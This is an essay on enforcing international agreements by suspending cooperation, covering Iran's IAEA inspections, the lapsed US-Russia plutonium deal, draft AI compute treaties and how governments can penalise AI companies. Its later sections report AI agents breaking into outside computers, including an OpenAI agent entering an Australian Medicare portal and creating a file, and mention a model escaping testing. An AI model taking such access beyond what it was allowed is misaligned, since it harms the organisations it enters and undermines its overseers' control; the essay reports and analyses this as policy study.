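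For a few weeks in 2025, cooperation seemed to be partly restored. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November, Grossi told the Board that Iran had since given access to almost all the unaffected facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement. Both accounts may be fair, because Iran was admitting inspectors to undamaged sites while keeping them away from the bombed ones and the uranium.

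On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections again. It returned only to Bushehr, in June and September.

The Board then reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association considered action by the Council unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Britain defended the referral, arguing that more than a year of patience had not improved Iran's cooperation (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026).

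The two sides remained far apart at the start of December 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that in November Iran told the IAEA it was committed to resuming full safeguards, but that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran, Russia and China jointly demanded an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against new attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

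The IAEA could issue a condemnation, but it could not stop the United States or Israel from threatening Iran. As in 2019, Iran was asking for something that only Washington could give. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" instead. A first exchange might cover the undamaged sites, where inspections would reveal little of use to an attacker, and leave the uranium until Iran had some assurance about its safety. That would delay the information the United States most wants, which may be why it has not happened.

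### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to each dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, together enough for about 17,000 weapons. They planned to start by 2018, under IAEA verification. Russia would burn its plutonium in fast reactors, and the United States would use a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into fuel for ordinary reactors.

Russia had some cause for complaint before it suspended the agreement. By September 2016, estimates of the American programme's cost had reached $50–60 billion, and the Obama administration wanted to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that diluted plutonium remained weapons-grade and that the United States could dig it up again. The US Department of Energy replied that recovering it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. The agreement allowed a change of method if both sides consented,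 but formal talks had not begun because Russia was waiting to see whether Congress would cancel the fuel plant.

President Putin suspended the plutonium agreement on 3 October 2016. The conditions for resuming it had little to do with plutonium. According to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016), the United States had to lift its Ukraine sanctions, compensate Russia for the damage they had caused, and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO after 2000. Russia's parliament wrote these conditions into law on 19 October, but no American government was going to accept them to restore the agreement.

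The suspension also weakened Russia's position on how the United States would dispose of its plutonium, the one question the agreement could have settled. An American official told Reif that the suspension "only reinforces the administration's intent" to dilute and bury the plutonium. The United States cancelled the South Carolina plant in 2018. Putin signed a law ending the agreement in October 2025, after nine years of suspension.

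### When the target answers with its own suspension

Two days after suspending the plutonium agreement, Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and called this a countermeasure to American sanctions. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had "just balanced from the legal point of view" the American freeze of 2014, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Suspends Joint Nuclear Research Agreement With U.S*. The suspension changed little in practice because the research had already stopped, but restarting it now required the agreement of two governments instead of one. In December 2014, Russia had also refused further American help in securing its nuclear materials, although that help protected Americans too.

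Mirrored suspension of this kind lets a government avoid looking weak and gives it something to trade. Restoring cooperation afterwards is difficult because each side considers its own measure a response and expects the other to move first. Ryabkov said that the ball was in the American court, while the United States regarded its sanctions as a response to the seizure of Crimea.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier assumed that both sides agree on when a suspension ends. Suppose instead that after every two-period suspension, the target responds with probability q by suspending cooperation for another two periods. The average interruption is then 2/(1 − q) periods. If q is 0.5, it lasts four periods instead of two, and if q is 0.9, it lasts 20. A short suspension can therefore do almost as much harm as a permanent one if the target is likely to retaliate.

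Before suspending cooperation, a government should consider what the target could withhold in return. Australia could easily bear France's retaliation in 1995, but North Korea could answer KEDO's suspension by ending the plutonium freeze. Once both sides have suspended something, simultaneous steps can help. Iran's offer of May 2019 to move in step with the other parties was sensible in that respect, but such an offer works only if someone on the other side is able to accept it.

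### The cost of suspending verification

Suspending verification can also hurt the side that suspends it. Russia feared that the United States would recover its buried plutonium, but by suspending the agreement it gave up the international verification that could have shown whether the United States was doing so. When New START's inspections ended, each government similarly lost information about the other's forces. The United States and its partners suspended only oil shipments to North Korea, but they lost the inspectors as well because both were part of the same deal.

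Inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and measurements that lets them account for all nuclear material since the last count. If the record breaks, they have to count everything again, and some of what happened in the meantime may be impossible to reconstruct. The IAEA says it will never recover its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made after monitoring stopped. It has a better chance of recounting the uranium, provided it can locate the material. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge over Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

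Satellite images can only partly replace inspections. The IAEA used commercial images to assess bomb damage, and in February 2026 it noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is. Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked before they could.

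The lack of independent monitoring also hurts Iran. If it has not moved its uranium or resumed enrichment, no independent observer can confirm this, and its enemies may act on their worst fears. The uncertainty might also make them more cautious, since they cannot be sure what an attack would destroy. That may be part of why the uncertainty appeals to Iran, though it did not prevent the attacks of February 2026.

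A state can suspend access to information without destroying it. When Iran cut back inspections in February 2021, it let the IAEA's cameras keep running and kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over if the United States lifted its sanctions. If the nuclear deal had been revived, inspectors could have used the recordings to fill in much of the gap. Iran removed the cameras in June 2022, as the IAEA's Board censured it for failing to cooperate, and never handed over the recordings. A more durable arrangement would have left sealed copies with a third party, so that neither side could destroy the record in a later dispute.

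## States that break an AI agreement

The disputes over Iran, North Korea and the plutonium agreement all concerned written deals that listed each side's obligations. By December 2026, no states had agreed to a binding limit on the computing power used for AI. But researchers have drafted such agreements, and some of the drafts specify what should happen to a violator.

### What the United States and China have agreed

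The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, reached their first accord on AI in Peru in November 2024, when they agreed to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland earlier that year had gone badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally assume any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap.

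After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

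The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state newspaper's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. President Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The dialogue's next round was due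 in November, but neither AsiaOne's report on the summit nor KJZZ's mentions one.

The incident channel was also unfinished. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

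Joint testing is more advanced, but only among friendly governments. In 2024 the American and British AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists this test. It depended on OpenAI's consent, and either government could have stopped without breaking a treaty.

If China let an AI system launch a major attack without human approval, the United States could accuse it of breaking a promise, much as it accused China of breaking the testing moratorium. The accusation would have even weaker support, because China published its moratorium, whereas the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mainly a television interview with an American official. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military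 AI*. Retorsion would still be lawful, but the United States would find it hard to persuade other countries that China had done anything wrong.

### How inspectors would find a breach

The most detailed proposals come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller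 runs would be unrestricted.

The ban would cover training runs that were already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

A longer text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the companion website to a 2025 book that argues the same case. It has similar limits and fills in much of the procedure. An International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance in roughly this order:

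- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state finds all its large groups of AI chips, moves them into declared facilities and gives the agency a register, which it updates at least every 90 days.
- The agency tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and states give it 14 days' notice before moving any.
- At the declared facilities, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic help the agency tell whether the chips are training a model or only running existing ones. It may also rerun a declared job on its own computers to see whether the declaration was honest.
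- If it receives credible information about a suspected site, it can demand access within 24 hours, provided that a majority of its Executive Council agrees.

A large group means more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip listed in the draft at 990 trillion operations a second. The limit is so low because larger groups can finish a run much faster. If chips achieve half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need 23 days.

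Both proposals also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to check than a data center. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, and think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### What the proposals would do to a violator

Under the treaty draft, a state that suspects another of a violation must first tell that state. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council decides by majority vote, with one vote per member and no vetoes.

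If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI facilities. These measures increase in severity, but the Council can choose any of them without trying a milder one first. For force, however, the draft requires states to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. A state that attacks must also publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop when they are met.

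The draft has a restoration condition for bombing but none for sanctions. This looks like a serious omission, given that UN sanctions on Iran have returned and nobody has a reliable way to lift them. The draft also has no clause on suspending a violator's vote, so a Council member accused of a breach could vote on its own case.

The legal basis for Protective Actions is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence and extends it to pre-emptive attacks, including attacks on countries that never joined. Parties might agree among themselves not to treat such attacks as aggression, but they can't consent for other countries. The draft is meant only as an illustration, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law.

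Scher and colleagues describe enforcement more briefly. It would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the violator's AI development. They think a small body would react faster, so their Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It might react quickly to a violation by a third country, but if one of the two broke the agreement, the other could not outvote it and would have to rely on its own intelligence and act alone.

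*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a less drastic system, in which developers could continue above a certain amount of computing power only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit their models and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The auditors would therefore find the breach, and the first penalty would be a pause in the developer's project. If the developer's government refused to enforce the pause, other governments would still have to decide what to withhold from that government.

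*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) offers lessons for such a treaty but no treaty text. It examines how security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological risks and on export controls work, and what happened when members did not comply. The needs it discusses include robust verification, effective enforcement, reasons for states to join, and a way to keep up with rapid technological change. The treaty draft partly meets the last need by letting the agency's head change the training limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council must approve the change. The draft does less to speed up enforcement. For example, the inspected state and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, and although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable ones, a guilty state could delay an inspection for days by objecting to names.

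### What other states could withhold

None of these proposals sets out a graduated suspension in detail, although an AI agreement would give its members a good deal to suspend:

| Benefit | When the violator would feel the loss | What the other states would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new AI chips | Gradually, as its stock falls behind | A rival manufacturer takes the business |
| Spare parts, repairs and software updates | Over months or years, as chips fail | Unpatched computers are easier for criminals to break into |
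| Cloud access, meaning rented use of chips elsewhere | Within hours | They can no longer see what the customer is running |
| Shared benefits, such as medical uses of approved models | At once | The public suffers for its government's decision |
| Exchange of research | Slowly | The violator's scientists know less about safety |
| Seats and votes in a joint body | At the next vote | The violator has less reason to attend |

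Cloud access is probably the most useful thing to suspend, because a provider can cut it off and restore it the same day. The exchange of safety research is a bad thing to suspend, because scientists working for a government that is secretly training a powerful model are the ones who most need to know how such models fail. The incident channel is also a bad thing to suspend. If China did not report an accident and the United States responded by keeping its own accidents secret, both countries would be in more danger. Suspending seats has few drawbacks, but Syria's loss of its vote at the OPCW did not make Assad's government give up any weapons.

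The United States now has little left to withhold from China. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the second-tier H200, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted their use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States.

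These controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, and China can't end them by behaving differently, so they are not a suspension in the sense used here. HeadTopics reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only because they would no longer be the most advanced by then. The United States therefore has about as little to threaten China with as it had with Pakistan in 1998.

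An agreement that included more trade would give both sides something to lose. Under the treaty draft, the agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. If a member violated the treaty, the agency could first require it to justify each shipment, and later refuse all sales to it, as with outsiders. Sales would resume once inspectors had accounted for the violator's chips. The treaty would have to authorise these steps explicitly, because otherwise a state that withheld promised sales would have to justify doing so as a countermeasure.

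### Six months without new chips

An invented example illustrates how quickly a halt to chip sales would work. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 AI chips and imports 60,000 more each month. It breaks an agreement, and its suppliers stop all sales for six months. At the end of that time it still has 1,000,000 chips, 26% fewer than the 1,360,000 it would otherwise have had.

But suppose that the forbidden project needs 200,000 chips, and the state has a million both on the day of the breach and six months later. It can give the project all the chips it needs and make cuts elsewhere, by running fewer chatbots or delaying a new weather model. If the suppliers halve their sales for three months and then stop them for the next three, the state ends up just 20% short.

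Withholding spare parts makes little difference. If 1% of the remaining chips fail each month and the state can't replace any of them, it still has about 941,000 chips after six months. Its stock would take more than 13 years to fall to 200,000.

Meanwhile, the project becomes easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 200,000 chips at the start of the suspension would need only about 115,000 by the end. An AI agreement might ban the research behind such improvements, but a state already breaking the agreement might well continue the research.

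A halt in chip sales works slowly because it stops only the flow of new chips, and the violator can keep using those it already has. The freeze on new loans to India in 1998 was slow to take effect for a similar reason. Measures that reduce the existing stock work faster. If the state also rented 360,000 chips from foreign cloud companies, those companies could take away as much computing power in one afternoon as the halt in sales would deny it in six months. An agency with inspectors on site could go further and order the state to switch its chips off, as the treaty draft allows when the agency can't tell what they are doing. A determined violator would ignore the order.

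Threatening to halt sales could still be worthwhile. After three years without imports, the state would have 1,000,000 chips instead of 3,160,000, or 68% fewer, and many of them would be out of date. A government that wants a strong AI industry for decades has reason to avoid that loss, like the patient state in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. But a halt would not stop a project that had already started, and the threat of one would not deter a government that expected the project to make it so powerful that it would no longer need anyone's chips.

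### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away may record an underground nuclear explosion, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Data centres are easier to find. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need about 140 megawatts even before cooling, and satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. Outsiders can't see whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The IAEA had the same problem with satellite images of Isfahan. Detection of undeclared data centres should therefore be good, but only as long as inspectors keep their access to the declared ones, which is one more reason not to suspend inspections in a dispute.

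Speed is a bigger difference. North Korea tested a bomb almost four years after losing its fuel oil. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped development alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also point out that progress is uneven. A single invention, the transformer architecture used in modern language models, was equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A response that took 18 months, as the IAEA's cuts to Iran's projects did, could easily come after the competition was over.

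The United States and China can also hurt each other through trade. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal supplies, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Shortly before the presidents' planned meeting in December, Sky News Arabia reported that China had suspended some of these restrictions until January 2027. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China would probably respond the same way if the United States suspended chip sales over a violation of an AI agreement. Because both sides have a lot of trade to lose, this dependence may discourage small violations, but it also discourages either side from responding to them.

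Whether a violator can buy chips elsewhere depends mostly on which country it is. The supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, so if the United States, China and the main manufacturing countries acted together, nearly any third country would have nowhere else to buy them. But China is building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, but he also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they wanted to rely on domestic suppliers. Trump said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Each year in which China buys fewer American chips reduces what an American suspension could achieve.

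Finally, a trained model is even harder to undo than a weapons programme. Iran could ship its enriched uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh it. But a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so a government that deleted it in front of inspectors could have kept another copy. The draft treaty would end Protective Actions once the forbidden activity had stopped or the violator had surrendered its chips, but it doesn't specify what should happen to a model the violator had already trained. A sensible condition for ending them would be continuous inspection of every large group of chips in the country, because a powerful model still needs many chips to do much. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the training in time, but they accept that if a model is dangerous merely to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

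### When suspension is too slow, and when it is useful

Large projects would move faster than almost any graduated response. At half their rated speed, 200,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. By the end of the five days the treaty draft gives an accused state to explain itself, they would have done 43 times the computation the limit allows, and after six months about 1,560 times. Scher and colleagues concede that a state that kept its chips could break out of the agreement quickly, whereas one that had lost both its chips and its chip factories might need a decade or more. Their proposal lets states keep chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they hope that strong verification and political will would be enough to stop a rogue state.

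That hope is reasonable for a small country facing the United States and China together, but much less so if the violator is one of those two. Nobody is likely to bomb data centres in a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and by then other states would already have suspended most of what they could. The injured power could then only suspend its own obligations and start training again, as the United States did with missiles in 2019. The prospect of a renewed race might deter a government that expected to lose it. But if MIRI's researchers are right about the danger, carrying out that threat would cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

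Most breaches would probably be much smaller. A state might submit its chip register three weeks late. A university might connect 40 chips without declaring them, or a company might describe a training run as something else without its government knowing. States would also disagree in good faith about counting, since the draft limits the modification of existing models to 10²³ FLOP and engineers can count operations in more than one way. In such cases, the accused government may have made a mistake or failed to control someone else, which is how the Chayeses explained most treaty violations.

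Other states would also have time to discover the violation. Forty H100s would need about two months to exceed the limit for modifying a model, and 19 months to train a forbidden one from scratch. Unless training methods had improved a great deal, the resulting model would be no better than those in public use in 2025. The low limit therefore leaves a gap between a small violator's first breach and the first real danger, though it can't do this for large violators. The gap narrows each year as algorithms improve.

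In the invented example, suppliers could withhold one month's deliveries while inspectors investigated such a breach. The state would have 60,000 fewer chips, a shortfall of just under 6%. If the accusation was false, the suppliers could deliver the chips late, and the state would have lost some time and perhaps a little value as newer chips came out. A wrongful act of sabotage would be harder to repair, and a wrongful air strike harder still.

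A hold of this kind would also be fairly easy to write into a treaty. The agency could stop approving deliveries whenever a state's register was more than 30 days overdue, and resume when the register arrived and inspectors had checked a sample of it. The trigger would be a date, so no government would have to accuse another of cheating. The state could also end the hold within days by its own actions.

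## AI companies that break an agreement

Companies develop most advanced AI models, so a company may well break an agreement that its government meant to keep. A company is usually easier to stop than a state because courts and regulators can order it to halt a project or pay a fine. It also depends on a few suppliers for computing power and on customers to pay for it. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid therefore fits an AI developer better than a nuclear-armed state.

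Most of this power lies with the company's home government. Other governments can restrict what the company sells in their countries, but they can't easily reach its data centres or staff, and trying may anger its home government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia over its rules for technology companies. A company can also challenge a penalty in court. The law of countermeasures applies only between states, so a government's authority over a company must come from its own law or a contract.

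### Promises, contracts and legal duties

A developer might publicly promise to test its models before release. If it breaks the promise, others usually can't sue, but they can stop doing any business with it that no contract requires, which is the commercial equivalent of retorsion. If it breaks a contract, the other party can use the remedies that the contract and the general law provide, which may include suspending its own performance. But a contract binds only those who made it, so a cloud company that has promised computing power to a developer can't normally withhold it just because the developer broke a promise to a government, unless the cloud contract allows that.

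A legal duty applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a regulator can enforce it within the limits of the statute. Voluntary promises are sometimes legally enforceable too. A company that advertises outside audits but never has them done may be deceiving its customers, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against such deception. A government can also make a voluntary promise binding by writing it into its purchasing contracts.

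### Who can withdraw what

A government can stop placing new orders with a company, let its contract lapse or exclude it from tenders, as Australia did with Dassault in 1995. It can also withhold the expertise of state testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which, unlike developers, can draw on secret information about weapons. But withdrawing testers would be an odd response to a skipped test, because it would reduce testing further.

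Cloud companies can act fastest, because a developer that rents its chips has none of its own to use instead. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a press report about mass surveillance of Palestinians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Cutting off a large AI developer would be harder, because cloud companies often own part of their customers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Chip manufacturers can refuse new sales, but a developer, like a state, can keep using the chips it already has.

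Rival developers can suspend joint research and access to their own models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service. According to Wired, Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception was sensible because the dispute was commercial and each company benefits from knowing how the other's models fail.

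### The European Union's powers

The EU has the most fully graded powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. It has four main steps available:

- It can request documents and other information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn that the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.
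- If the answer is inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself.
- It can require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk.
- It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw it, a power that Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% limit is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. A market restriction is closer to a graduated suspension than a fine is, because it can end when the company fixes the problem. However, it also deprives European customers of the model.

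All uses of these powers reported by early December 2026 were information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. The AI Office had tried persuasion before it used its formal powers, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

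In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers that summer. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or browsing websites. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description of what the requests covered is similar to Mondaq's description of the August requests, so the ones she disclosed may not have been new.

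It is uncertain whether the Act covers those incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, whereas these agents were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, two equally careless tests could have different legal consequences if only one model escaped. The official's position also seems to conflict with Stan's statement that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the official is right, the EU could do little about a skipped test until the developer had released the model.

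### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and a board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

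The accord provides no penalty for a signatory that fails to do this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the auditor would report this to the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the report or send it to the government, so other signatories might not learn of a breach.

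The signatories might also disagree about whether a failure had occurred. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They could use those meetings to agree on a definition of failure. Without a shared definition, a government that wanted to withhold contracts from a company for breaking the accord would have to write its own.

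### Google and the Seoul commitments

A dispute over earlier promises shows what can happen without such a definition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, Google among them, promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deploying them. They also promised to report publicly on how they were doing this and to explain the role of outsiders such as governments. They made exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

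Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. It published a short safety document 22 days later and a fuller one after that. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Time magazine reported that Google had given the institute access only after the release.

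The accusation was reasonable, since millions of people could use the model before anyone outside Google had read its safety results. But the commitments set no deadline for publication, and Google could argue that an experimental release was not a full deployment. The politicians asked for more specific terms, including a fixed timetable for safety reports and a statement that deployment begins when the public can use a model. Apparently no government withheld anything from Google over the dispute. Setting a condition for restoring cooperation would have been hard anyway, because Google had published the missing documents months before the letter.

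### Australia and OpenAI

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. At the portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

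OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some of the delay was on the Australian side, where staff first noticed the email the next afternoon and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

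The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, protested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a review. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as advising the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, but Albanese said it would be compulsory. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation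 in 2027.

None of these steps took anything away from OpenAI. In 1995, by contrast, Australia froze defence cooperation with France the day after Chirac announced his tests. The response to OpenAI was milder partly because Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. Australia also wanted to work with the company. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman in early September, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that he still favoured engaging with AI companies after the breach.

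The government also had few legal options. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to. Prosecution was theoretically possible, but it isn't clear that OpenAI broke any law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Head Topics states that it broke none. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

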